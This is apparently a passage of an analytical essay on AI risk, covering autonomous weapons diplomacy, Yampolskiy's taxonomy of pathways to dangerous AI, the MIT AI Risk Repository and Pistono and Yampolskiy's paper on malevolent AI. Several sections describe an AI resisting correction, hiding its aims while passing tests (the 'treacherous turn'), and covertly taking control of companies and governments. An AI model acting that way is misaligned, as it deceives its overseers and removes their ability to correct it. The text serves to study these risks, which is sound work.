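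Reports from November 2026 also disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control, and mentions experts who think fully autonomous ones are months away. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say armies have already deployed drones that strike independently in some instances, though not widely.

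The forecast of "years, not decades" therefore looks about right, partly because "years" is vague. Human Rights Watch's estimate of 20 to 30 years now looks too long, and Russell's colleagues who said 18 months were too optimistic about deployment, though perhaps not about the underlying technology. But the sceptics were right about the laws of war. Software that recognises infantry cannot necessarily recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that the systems she has seen do not understand such signals as a human would.

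### Cheap drones, mostly with pilots

The signatories correctly predicted that autonomous weapons would be cheap to produce. The Decoder reports that a Ukrainian company called The Fourth Law mass-produces a terminal guidance module for $50 to $100. ZIR, a recognition system about the size of a bar of soap, fits on several kinds of drone. Its developers trained it on publicly available data.

The module soon pays for itself. If a drone costs $500, an illustrative figure, and hits its target 15% of the time, the army spends about $3,300 per hit. If a $100 module raises the hit rate to 75%, the army spends $800 per hit. An army short of money has more reason to buy the module than a rich one.

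Mass production has so far mainly been of remotely piloted drones. Ukraine produced around two million drones in 2024, and its armed forces bought 10,000 with AI enhancements, or about one for every 200 produced. The proportion has probably risen since, but the figures that Ukrainian officials quote are of little use for measuring autonomy because they cover all drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). The defence ministry logged more than 819,000 video-verified drone strikes in 2025, according to Gamereactor's *Ukraina sier at droner nå ødelegger over 80 % av fiendens mål*. The ministry also gives units points for verified strikes, which they can spend on new equipment, so units have a reason to make their strikes look successful.

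Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video with no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable keeps a human in control, but trailing one for 100 miles is impractical. Autonomy may therefore spread first in long-range strikes, where pilots also have the most trouble keeping contact.

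### Is there an arms race?

States are clearly competing. Ukraine and Russia each adapt to the other's drones and jammers, and Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries developing AI-based weapons. It is less clear that the letter correctly explained how the race would start. The signatories expected it to begin when a major military power pushed ahead, but the fastest development happened in Ukraine, a medium-sized country that was fighting off an invasion and short of soldiers. That development might have happened even if every great power had held back.

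A race specifically in autonomous weapons is harder to establish. The UN General Assembly was still describing an arms race as an "emerging" risk in December 2025. But a government that cannot inspect its rival's software may assume the worst. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre records that Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were among the states that abstained when the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024. All five border Russia, which voted against it. They may have doubted that Russia would give up the weapons if they did.

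The letter's definition also left out one of the main military uses of AI, software that proposes targets for a person to approve, even if that person does little more than click. Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, Antena 3 reports, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate alone doesn't prove that officers checked targets carelessly, since many can work at once, but outsiders cannot tell how long anyone spent on each target.

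### How one state can stop a treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Convention works by consensus, so in practice any one of its 128 parties can block negotiations on a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of exploiting this rule.

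Supporters of a treaty turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2023, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against it and the United States voted for it, according to Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). The next year's vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In 2025, the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

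These majorities have had little effect because UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind states to disarm. In its 2025 resolution, the Assembly asked the Convention's members to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", which sent the matter back to the one body where Russia could block it.

American policy also hardened. According to the United Nations, the United States joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing a separate resolution on military AI in 2025. In September 2026, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a human check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

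The Convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, opened on 16 November 2026. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an agreement, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty within a year. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

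Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, though Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key phrases were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday delegates tried a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone knew what that was. By about two on Saturday morning the text called for states to negotiate an "instrument" containing prohibitions and restrictions. An instrument need not be a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the prohibitions had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

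The majority gave way because under consensus the alternative to a weak text is usually no text, so the wording moved towards whatever the most reluctant state would accept. Consensus also lets a second reluctant state stay in the background. RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats described the American delegation as looking for a compromise and the Russians as stalling on purpose, but the United States had not wanted binding rules either, and none were agreed. The positions of France and Germany are unclear, because WGCU lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, whereas Antena 3 lists them among the opponents of a binding law.

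Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. A group of government experts now has two years to develop the instrument and may recommend that it become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. But any protocol will also need consensus, so Russia can use its veto again in 2028.

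States that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in 2008. The big military powers could refuse to join, though a treaty may still influence them. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, yet it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU. But landmines were an old weapon, and armies may be less willing to give up one they have just started to find useful. Because no ban exists, nobody has been able to test the letter's unstated premise that a ban would change what states build.

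### Would researchers refuse?

The letter's signatories also claimed that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge that went further than the letter. Those who signed it promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Thousands of researchers signed, as did Google DeepMind as an organisation. Outsiders cannot check whether every signatory has kept the pledge, and it does not bind anyone else.

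Company promises have proved easier to reverse. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments to support national security. Google did not announce that it would build autonomous weapons, and its new principles still call for human oversight.

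Early in 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Its objection to the weapons was narrower than the letter's. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them, an objection that weakens as the models improve.

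Refusals by the leading laboratories would not stop the weapons now appearing in Ukraine, because their makers don't need the most advanced models. A small firm can build a recognition system like ZIR with public data and pocket-sized hardware. Even if most researchers kept the 2018 pledge, a few hundred willing engineers could equip an army.

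## Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI

The open letter of July 2015 dealt with one kind of weapon. Later that year, Yampolskiy tried to list every way an AI system could become dangerous. His taxonomy has eight categories, and military robots are only part of one. Science fiction mostly depicts a machine becoming self-aware and rebelling, which he thought was probably the least likely route. As far as he knew, nobody had yet classified the other routes systematically.

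Yampolskiy classified dangerous AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by what made them dangerous. Deliberate human action, human error and interference from the environment are external causes, while self-modification by the system is an internal one. The two stages and four causes give eight categories, which he labelled a to h.

| When the system became dangerous | On purpose (external) | By mistake (external) | Environment (external) | Independently (internal) |
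|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | a | c | e | g |
| Post-deployment | b | d | f | h |

### The eight cells

People other than programmers could sabotage an AI system before its release (cell a). Yampolskiy suggests that a tester or even a janitor with the right access could alter the software, and that an outsider could supply unsafe training data. He also puts in this cell systems whose makers intend them to be harmful, such as robot soldiers, intelligent computer viruses, and software that commits crimes while shielding its creator from legal responsibility.

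Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, applied the matrix to machine learning and separated these two situations. The difference matters for defence because a company can catch a corrupt tester by having a second person check every change, but this doesn't help if the whole company wants the harm.

The hacker who flips the sign of a medical system's goal acts after the system's release (cell b). Some of the other methods in this cell need no technical skill. A person can lie to the system, order it to do something illegal, or, if it values its own survival, blackmail it by threatening to destroy it. Activists who believe that all intelligent beings should be free might help an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory whose staff never meant to release it.

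Designers can also make a system dangerous by mistake (cell c), through bugs or badly chosen goals. The worst mistake may be forgetting to make the system accept correction, because it may then resist attempts to fix the others. Mistakes can also happen once people are using the system (cell d). For example, it might mishear "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach". Yampolskiy also imagines a computer that reads its user's thoughts to save typing, and acts on a nightmare.

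Dangerous AI can also come from the environment. Astronomers searching for extraterrestrial life might receive a signal that contains a complete AI, with no guarantee that it is friendly (cell e). A cosmic ray might flip a single bit in a deployed machine's memory (cell f), which would be disastrous if that bit recorded whether the machine was friendly. Yampolskiy concedes that this is highly unlikely, and an engineer could make it much less likely by storing several copies of the bit.

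The last column covers systems that change themselves. A "seed" AI that repeatedly improves its own design might become independent enough to ignore its built-in rules (cell g). An AI that already exceeds human ability might behave well for years and pass every test while waiting for a chance to take over (cell h). Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

The boundaries between cells are often unclear. Most of the undetected bugs in cell d must have been in the software before its release, so they differ from the bugs in cell c in when they do damage rather than in when somebody made the mistake. For systems that improve themselves, Yampolskiy admits that the line between the two stages is "very blurry" and suggests dividing them by whether the AI has reached superhuman ability, which gives the last column a different timeline. He also says that most problems could fit several cells and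 that he listed each where he thought it most likely to occur. The matrix therefore works better as a checklist than as a way to assign each case to a single cell.

### Tay

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within a day it began posting racist abuse and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised, blamed a coordinated attack by some users and admitted that it had overlooked the weakness they exploited.

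If that account is right, Tay belongs in cell b, because people corrupted it on purpose after its release. But Microsoft's oversight was a design mistake before release, which is cell c, and it went unnoticed until the public found it, which is cell d. Tay could even fit cell h, where Yampolskiy includes any AI that learns from bad examples, "like a human raised by wolves". He mentions there that IBM's Watson picked up swearing from bad data. Somebody chose to give Watson that data, so it's hard to see why he treated the cause as internal.

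*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), by Yampolskiy and "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft (apparently the company's spelling checker), includes the chatbot Tay in a timeline of AI failures described there as leaving out "hacking or other intentional causes". Yampolskiy therefore seems to have regarded Tay as an accident, while Microsoft blamed an attack.

Both descriptions are partly true, but a single cell would record only one of them, and they suggest different remedies. Microsoft could have banned the hostile users if they were the cause, but if the cause was poor design, it should have tested Tay against such users before launch or not let it learn from strangers at all.

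### A language model that writes fake news

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is a database of AI risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere built on Yampolskiy's scheme. It classifies using a large language model to write fake news for political gain as cell b (on purpose, post-deployment).

Using a language model to write a fake news article fits what Yampolskiy wrote, since he included people who give an AI harmful orders. It doesn't fit the heading of his matrix, "How and When did AI become Dangerous", because the model is the same before and after it writes the article, and other people may be using it for harmless tasks. A hacker who flips the sign of a medical system's goal changes the system itself, and engineers can find and repair that change. In the fake news case there is nothing in the model to repair,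 although its developers could train it to refuse such requests.

The same is true of the adversarial examples that Otjacques puts in cell b. He describes an experiment in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier they had not altered classified it as a speed limit sign under every condition they tested.

The classification also depends on the user's purpose. Suppose a student asks the model for a summary of an election and it invents a scandal. The result might match the propagandist's article word for word, but it would belong under mistakes, in cell d. Someone who has only the text cannot tell which cell is right. If the propagandist had trained a model specifically to write fake news, his article would belong in cell a.

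### A weapon that works as its army intended

A robot soldier that kills the enemies its army wanted killed seems an easy case for cell a, because its makers built it to be dangerous. Yampolskiy calls robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons the main type of purposefully dangerous AI.

But he puts the Islamic State's AI for enforcing Sharia law in cell c, among the mistakes, although its makers build it correctly. Like the robot soldier, it does exactly what its makers want, and outsiders consider it a threat. If anything, it fits cell a better than the soldier does, because it might be hostile to people its makers have never met, whereas an army may use its robot only to repel an invasion.

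"On purpose" can mean that a system's builders intended it to be dangerous or that they intended evil. An army intends its weapon to be dangerous, but it may not intend anything it would call evil. If cell a contains every system built to be dangerous, it contains every AI weapon, including those that defend a country lawfully. If it contains only malevolent systems, someone has to decide which armies are malevolent, a distinction the matrix does not include.

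### Is deliberate malevolence the worst case?

Yampolskiy gave the most weight to intentional malevolent design, and he argues for this in a few sentences.

Yampolskiy starts from the premise that a purposeful designer can build in "all other types of unsafe modules". Someone could deliberately include any flaw that might arise by accident, such as a goal that ignores human safety or a refusal to accept correction. The worst AI that someone could build on purpose is therefore at least as dangerous as the worst that could arise by accident. He infers that deliberately malevolent AI is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, and so deserves the most attention.

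The first step is sound if the malicious designer is as capable as the well-meaning one. Even a fault that nobody understands, such as an unforeseen result of self-improvement, is no great obstacle, because the malicious designer can start the same process without precautions. But real malicious designers may have much less money and talent. Yampolskiy writes that the risk grows with the system's intelligence, so an accident at the richest laboratory could be worse than anything a terrorist group could build. His best reply would be that the group could steal or hack the laboratory's system. He and Pistono also include governments in their 2016 list of possible malevolent designers.

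A malicious designer's ability to include every kind of fault in an AI does not give them a reason to do so. An army that wants a useful weapon needs it to understand commands correctly and to stop when the war is over. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker later restated the premise in a form that is harder to defend, that purposeful design is "just as likely to include all other types of safety problems". Malicious engineers presumably remove most bugs, as other engineers do, because they want their systems to work. Most people who want to do harm want to do a limited amount, so they have a reason to include an off switch, though a designer who wanted to kill everybody might leave it out.

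His claim about defence is more persuasive. Unlike a bug, a malicious designer can study the defences, test a system against them and try again, and will not report faults or cooperate with inspectors. The contrast is weaker for very intelligent systems, because an accidentally misaligned AI that hides its aims until it can act on them is also an adversary, although a deliberately malevolent one still has at least one human helper from the start.

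Even if all of this is correct, it ranks only the worst cases, and a problem's importance also depends on how likely it is. Otjacques notes that the matrix covers the paths to dangerous AI regardless of their likelihood or the severity of the damage.

Expected harm is the harm an event would do multiplied by its probability. To use invented numbers, suppose that a malevolent AI would kill 10 million people and has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in a given year, while an accident would kill 100,000 people and has a one in 100 chance. The expected deaths are 100 from the malevolent AI and 1,000 from the accident, so the accident has ten times the expected harm even though the malevolent AI would kill a hundred times as many people. If the chance of a malevolent AI were one in 1,000, its expected deaths would rise to 10,000 and the order would reverse. Yampolskiy gives no probabilities,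 so we can't tell from his argument which risk has the greater expected harm.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery, so AI safety should aim for no successful attacks at all, whereas ordinary cybersecurity only tries to reduce their number. Even if only the worst case matters when it is bad enough, that doesn't make malevolence a greater danger than accident. If either could cause human extinction, their worst cases are equally bad, and the only way to rank them is by how likely each is.

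Yampolskiy could also have defended his work on deliberate malevolence by noting that hardly anyone else was studying it. A neglected problem can deserve the next researcher's time even if its expected harm is smaller than that of other problems, provided the researcher can do something about it.

Yampolskiy expects that once AI is widespread, "little could be done" about deliberate harm before or after deployment. He mentions a proposal that an early, benevolent superintelligence might take control and stop anyone from building a malevolent one, but thinks it very likely to fail, partly because the malevolent one might come first. He also writes that very little can be done until the deliberate creation of malevolent AI is recognised as a crime. Even then, a state that built such an AI would be unlikely to prosecute itself.

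### Critics who expect only side effects

In 2015, many AI researchers thought worries about dangerous AI were overblown. Yampolskiy calls such people "AI risk deniers" and says they argue that the supposed dangers are side effects that depend on how engineers build a system and may never appear. He replies that this argument cannot apply to systems that are dangerous by design.

The reply works as an answer to that argument, because a critic can reasonably expect engineers to find and fix a fault they never wanted, but not one they put in on purpose. The reply also doesn't depend on superintelligence, since people were already writing computer viruses and arming drones.

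The taxonomy does not answer critics who doubt that anyone can build a superintelligent machine, since malicious intent would not make such a machine possible. Malicious designers also face engineering problems. Someone who wants an AI to rob one bank has to specify that goal and keep the software from doing anything else, and may fail at both. General destruction is an easier goal because the designer doesn't much mind what gets destroyed.

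Yampolskiy's reply also defends only work on deliberate harm, which may be less than he wanted. He concludes that critics cannot undermine the importance of AI safety as "a significant subfield of cybersecurity". A critic could accept this, support more research on hackers and saboteurs, and still think that research on accidental misalignment is a waste of time. Most of the field was then working on accidents, so the reply leaves most of it undefended.

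### How the MIT AI Risk Repository rebuilt the matrix

Yampolskiy's taxonomy was also useful to researchers with no particular interest in malevolent AI. Slattery and colleagues at MIT wanted a common way to describe the risks in dozens of separate lists. They started from his taxonomy because it was simple, comprehensive, highly cited and clear enough in its definitions. He had not defined deployment, so they took it to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

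Researchers who tried to sort real entries with Yampolskiy's scheme found that "cause" was too broad. The four columns combine the question of who or what produced the danger with the question of whether anybody meant it. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe intention, while "independently" describes who acted. A system that changes itself might do so either as part of a plan or by mistake.

The researchers first split cause into two variables, one for whether it was internal or external and one for intent. Three of them then coded a set of risks and still found it hard to say where a cause began and ended, since intention and timing seemed to be causes as well. In practice they had mostly been recording whether a human or an AI system acted, so they replaced cause with "actor", which they later called "entity". They had used "environment" only when there was no actor, so they moved it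 out of intent. After three rounds, they had a taxonomy with three variables:

- Entity: a human, an AI system, or other.
- Intent: intentional, unintentional, or other.
- Timing: pre-deployment, post-deployment, or other.

"Other" also covers risks that a source describes ambiguously or that fit more than one heading. The three variables allow 27 combinations, compared with Yampolskiy's eight cells. Coders can record a treacherous turn as something an AI system does intentionally, so it no longer has to share a category with a chatbot's rudeness. The new scheme does not settle how to classify Tay, though coders could at least choose "other" as the entity when people and software caused the harm together.

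The MIT AI Risk Repository released its first version in August 2024, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). By March 2026, Slattery and colleagues had collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and could classify 1,480 of them by cause.

| Share of risks | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| Human as entity | 34% | 38% |
| AI system as entity | 51% | 42% |
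| Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |

In 2026, the intent behind the remaining 30% was unclear or mixed. The 35% for intentional risks includes more than risks involving malicious people, because Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and the goal can belong to an AI system. About half of the risks they list under AI systems pursuing their own goals are intentional in this sense.

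The combinations in which a human acts intentionally add up to about 23% of the risks. This overstates misuse, because it includes people who expect a harm without aiming at it, such as an employer who knows that automation will eliminate jobs. The researchers' "malicious actors and misuse" category contains 16% of the risks, although 73% of the documents mention it.

Yampolskiy worried most about his cell a, but its nearest equivalent, intentional human action before deployment, accounts for only 2% of the risks. Intentional human action after deployment, roughly his cell b, accounts for 18% and is the most common combination. People who compile lists of AI risks evidently think much more about the misuse of finished systems than about malicious people building their own.

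These percentages measure how often people have listed each kind of risk. If 40 lists include disinformation, it counts at least 40 times, however likely it is. Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity, so the Repository cannot supply the probabilities missing from Yampolskiy's argument. A single person coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way.

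The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same taxonomy to reports of actual harm, mostly from the news, and one version classes 51% of incidents as intentional. Of the 426 incidents it attributes to malicious actors, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, which are very different from an AI intended to kill everyone. Only 2% of all incidents were pre-deployment. That figure may be too low, since saboteurs are unlikely to report themselves and the damage might not show until after release.

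## The 2016 paper on how to create a malevolent AI

Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that deliberately malevolent AI was the most dangerous kind. In 2016, he and Federico Pistono asked who would build one and what conditions would help them. Their paper, *Unethical Research*, sounds like a manual but contains no code, design or experiment. They had found hundreds of papers proposing ways to make AI safe but, as far as they knew, none explaining how to make it malevolent. Security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, and Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted AI safety researchers to do the same.

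### Eleven possible creators

Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might create a malevolent AI, and say the list is far from complete. They don't sort it, but the entries fall roughly into four groups by motive.

| Motive | Possible creators |
|---|---|
| Advantage | Militaries that want dominance; governments that want hegemony, control over people or the fall of other governments; villains who want to take over the world |
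| Profit | Corporations that break the law to destroy competitors; hackers who steal information or resources; criminals who want a machine to take the risk and the blame |
| Destruction | Doomsday cults; depressed people who want to die by AI; psychopaths who want to get into the history books by any means |
| Proving a point | People who deny that AI is risky and ignore caution to show it; unethical AI safety researchers who build dangerous systems to justify their funding |

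Some entries could go elsewhere. Hackers sometimes want to wreck things, and the unethical researcher is after a salary as much as an argument.

Few of these creators want a malevolent AI in the strict sense, one with harmful goals of its own. A corporation that wants a monopoly needs an obedient tool. The risk denier doesn't want any harm, so any harm would be accidental. The unethical researcher needs only to alarm the people who give out grants. Only the doomsday cult clearly wants a machine that would keep destroying things without further orders.

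### Safety advice turned upside down

The paper's central device is to reverse the precautions that writers on AI risk recommend, since "simply inverting the advice" would often produce a dangerous system. Pistono and Yampolskiy give four general examples: releasing a system onto the internet without testing it, giving it unlimited access to information about people, setting it goals without checking their side effects, and putting it in charge of critical infrastructure.

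"Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence" oddly attributes these choices to designers who are ill-informed but not malicious. The examples describe carelessness, but even a cult that hoped to end the world would want to test its system, if only to avoid attracting attention too early. Inverting safety advice therefore works for goals but much less well for engineering. A competent malicious designer would follow most of a safety manual and change only the system's purpose, so an inspector who looked only for sloppy work would miss the project.

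Malicious designers may not need to invert guidance on aligning AI. In *Existential Terrorism*, a study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) observe that a terrorist could simply ignore it. They think the resources needed to build a superintelligence matter more. If it took a massive data centre, terrorists would struggle to get one, though a radicalised employee with access might succeed. If a laptop and a cloud connection were enough, many more people could try.

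### No oversight board

Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss two conditions at length, and the first is the absence of an oversight board. Yampolskiy had earlier proposed treating research on AGI, a system able to solve problems of any kind, as unethical, much as many governments treat human cloning. A board of experts would decide whether each AI project might lead to AGI. Pistono and Yampolskiy doubted that a board would stop AGI research but thought it would at least slow it.

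Anyone who wanted to build a malevolent AI would therefore want to prevent the board from being set up. One way is to spread enough doubt that the public believes the experts disagree, as campaigners have done with evolution and climate change. Another is to persuade a single government, preferably of a very small country, to stay out of a treaty against AGI.

The second method is more likely to work. Suppose each of 193 countries independently has a 99% chance of joining, which is an invented and generous figure. The chance that all join is 0.99 to the power of 193, or about 14%. But a tiny country outside the treaty would still need computers and engineers, and members could refuse to supply them. The discussion was also rather hypothetical in 2016, since no global board or treaty existed to sabotage.

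### Closed source code

The other condition is closed source code, which the owner keeps secret. Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that closed software is less secure than open software, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows how it works. Secrecy would also let a malicious group work unobserved by claiming to protect trade secrets or "national security". They call the existence of non-free software unethical but admit that a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely. They welcome the recent announcement of OpenAI, then a non-profit with more than $1 billion in pledges, as a promising step.

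"Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence" also raises the best objection to its own view, which is that if the code of a safe AI is open, people who could never have built one can convert it into a malevolent one. The paper tentatively replies that more people have historically wanted to fix software than to do damage with it, but leaves the matter unresolved.

Their reply works better for bugs than for malevolence. When a volunteer finds a flaw and publishes a fix, everyone who installs it is safer. But volunteers can't fix an altered copy that a cult keeps on its own computers. Open code also reveals less about a system that learned its behaviour from data, because the code mostly describes how the system learned, not what it learned.

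### What a defender learns

Pistono and Yampolskiy acted responsibly in withholding details useful to attackers, but their decision leaves defenders with little. Unlike a typical security paper, *Unethical Research* doesn't identify a particular flaw that a manufacturer could repair. Their own rule on what to withhold would have let them publish a flaw that somebody could fix quickly.

The paper's remaining contributions are a reminder that some designers may mean harm and two warning signs, secrecy and resistance to oversight. Neither sign is much use to an investigator, because ordinary companies also keep their code secret and lobby against regulation. The paper is slightly more useful to policymakers, because it gives them a reason for outside inspection that doesn't depend on finding the developer incompetent.

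Pistono and Yampolskiy seem to have thought of the paper as a beginning. They end by challenging other researchers to find specific problems that could lead to malevolent AI, and ask them to publish solutions before releasing any dangerous source code. Researchers later deliberately built harmful systems to study them.

### Ten outcomes

Pistono and Yampolskiy also rank what a malevolent superintelligence might attempt, from least to most damaging. They say that the order is subjective.

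1. Monopolise resources such as money, land, water and computer hardware.
2. Take political control of governments, international corporations, professional societies and charities.
3. Reveal information hazards.
4. Set up total surveillance, even of thoughts.
5. Force everyone to have a brain implant through which it can control them.
6. Enslave humankind.
7. Torture people, perhaps endlessly by simulating them.
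8. Kill the entire species.
9. Destroy or irreversibly change the planet, much of the solar system or even the universe.
10. Do something worse that nobody has yet imagined.

The order is open to dispute. "Unethical Research" calls extinction arguably the worst outcome for humans because it can't be undone, yet ranks it eighth. Endless torture can't be undone either, and many people would rather die than endure it. An information hazard could be almost harmless or lead to a catastrophe, so it has no obvious place in the ranking.

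The list of outcomes is more informative when read alongside the list of eleven creators. A dictator might want any of the first six outcomes, and a corporation would welcome the first two. The doomsday cult is almost the only creator that wants the eighth or ninth.

### From people with goals to a machine with goals

Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of creators describes people who would use AI to pursue their own goals, but their discussion of the effects on society describes the AI itself as the one acting. It sets up a network of companies, employs humans who don't know who is in charge, and could dominate the market within a decade or less. It also stages coups, lobbies legislators and may enter politics. The paper never explains who told it to do any of this. The conclusion remarks that the damage depends on "whose bidding the system is doing", then lists the ten things the superintelligence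 might attempt.

The slide mixes up three different problems. Suppose a company builds an AI to ruin its competitors. If the AI does so on the company's orders, this is misuse. If the AI instead starts its own business empire against the company's wishes, it is misaligned, and the company has suffered an accident. The AI is malevolent in the strict sense only if somebody meant it to turn out that way.

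*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) avoids the confusion by classifying omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intends it. If nobody does, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise the intent belongs to a state, an institution, a few individuals or an AI. Each scenario goes in the first category that fits, so an AI that a small cult builds to kill everyone belongs under individuals. The AI category is only for omnicide that no human intended.

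Under Critch and Tsimerman's rule, if a state means to kill some enemy soldiers and automated drones escalate the fighting until almost everyone is dead, the omnicide is intentional, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. This is a strange result, since most people would call the deaths an accident. Still, Critch and Tsimerman's question about who holds the intent would have helped Pistono and Yampolskiy, and it applies equally well to coups and surveillance.

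### Would a malevolent AI use force?

Pistono and Yampolskiy thought a malevolent AI very unlikely to use military force against people unless everything else failed, whereas the signatories of the 2015 open letter feared weapons. Armies are hard to hide, and an open attack gives people time to organise a defence. The AI would do better to set governments against each other and stay unnoticed while humanity weakened itself. Pistono and Yampolskiy write that humans resort to force when they have more efficient options because of their evolutionary past, which a machine wouldn't share.

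This is consistent with the letter, whose signatories had human attackers in mind. A warlord who wants to empty a valley of its people has little reason to be subtle, and a terrorist wants people to see the attack. Hiding makes most sense for an attacker that everyone else would unite against. The prediction therefore doesn't apply to the robot soldiers in the first entry of the paper's list of creators.

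It also holds only while the AI is weaker than the people who might oppose it. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, AI systems run companies whose human employees carry out their instructions, much as Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined. Later, two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots, and a global war follows. Both accounts are stories, without evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

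### Torres on who would destroy the world

Émile Torres took up a broader version of the question in the same year. Torres writes about existential risks, which are those that could cause human extinction or permanently cripple humanity's prospects. In *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, Torres (2016) complained that researchers studied dangerous technologies but neglected the people who might want to use them, even though a tool generally needs someone to use it.

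Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, proposed asking who would press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had access to one. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die too. That excludes most states and terrorists. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change the world and still exist afterwards, and even suicide bombers usually die for a group they want to survive.

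Torres was left with five types of dangerous agent:

- superintelligent machines
- individuals or groups with idiosyncratic motives, such as school shooters
- ecoterrorists, who may think the biosphere would be better off without people
- religious terrorists, above all apocalyptic ones
- rogue states, which might impose a permanent tyranny but are unlikely to seek extinction

Later that year, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) added negative utilitarians, who believe that morality is about minimising suffering. Some versions of that view seem to imply that we should end humanity, because doing so would end human suffering.

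Few of the eleven kinds of malevolent AI creator listed by Pistono and Yampolskiy would press a button that killed everyone, including themselves. Militaries, governments, corporations and criminals need other people alive to dominate or rob. A depressed person may want to die without wanting others to die, and a psychopath who wants a place in history needs survivors to remember him. Doomsday cults are the most likely to press the button, but Torres found no notable group that had sought both its own death and everyone else's. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to start an apocalyptic war but expected its own members to survive.

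Torres also distinguishes more clearly between tools and agents, classing narrow AI as a tool and any system with at least human-level intelligence as an agent in its own right. Programmers who deliberately make such a system hostile also count as dangerous agents, though the system itself directly causes the catastrophe.

### How common are such people?

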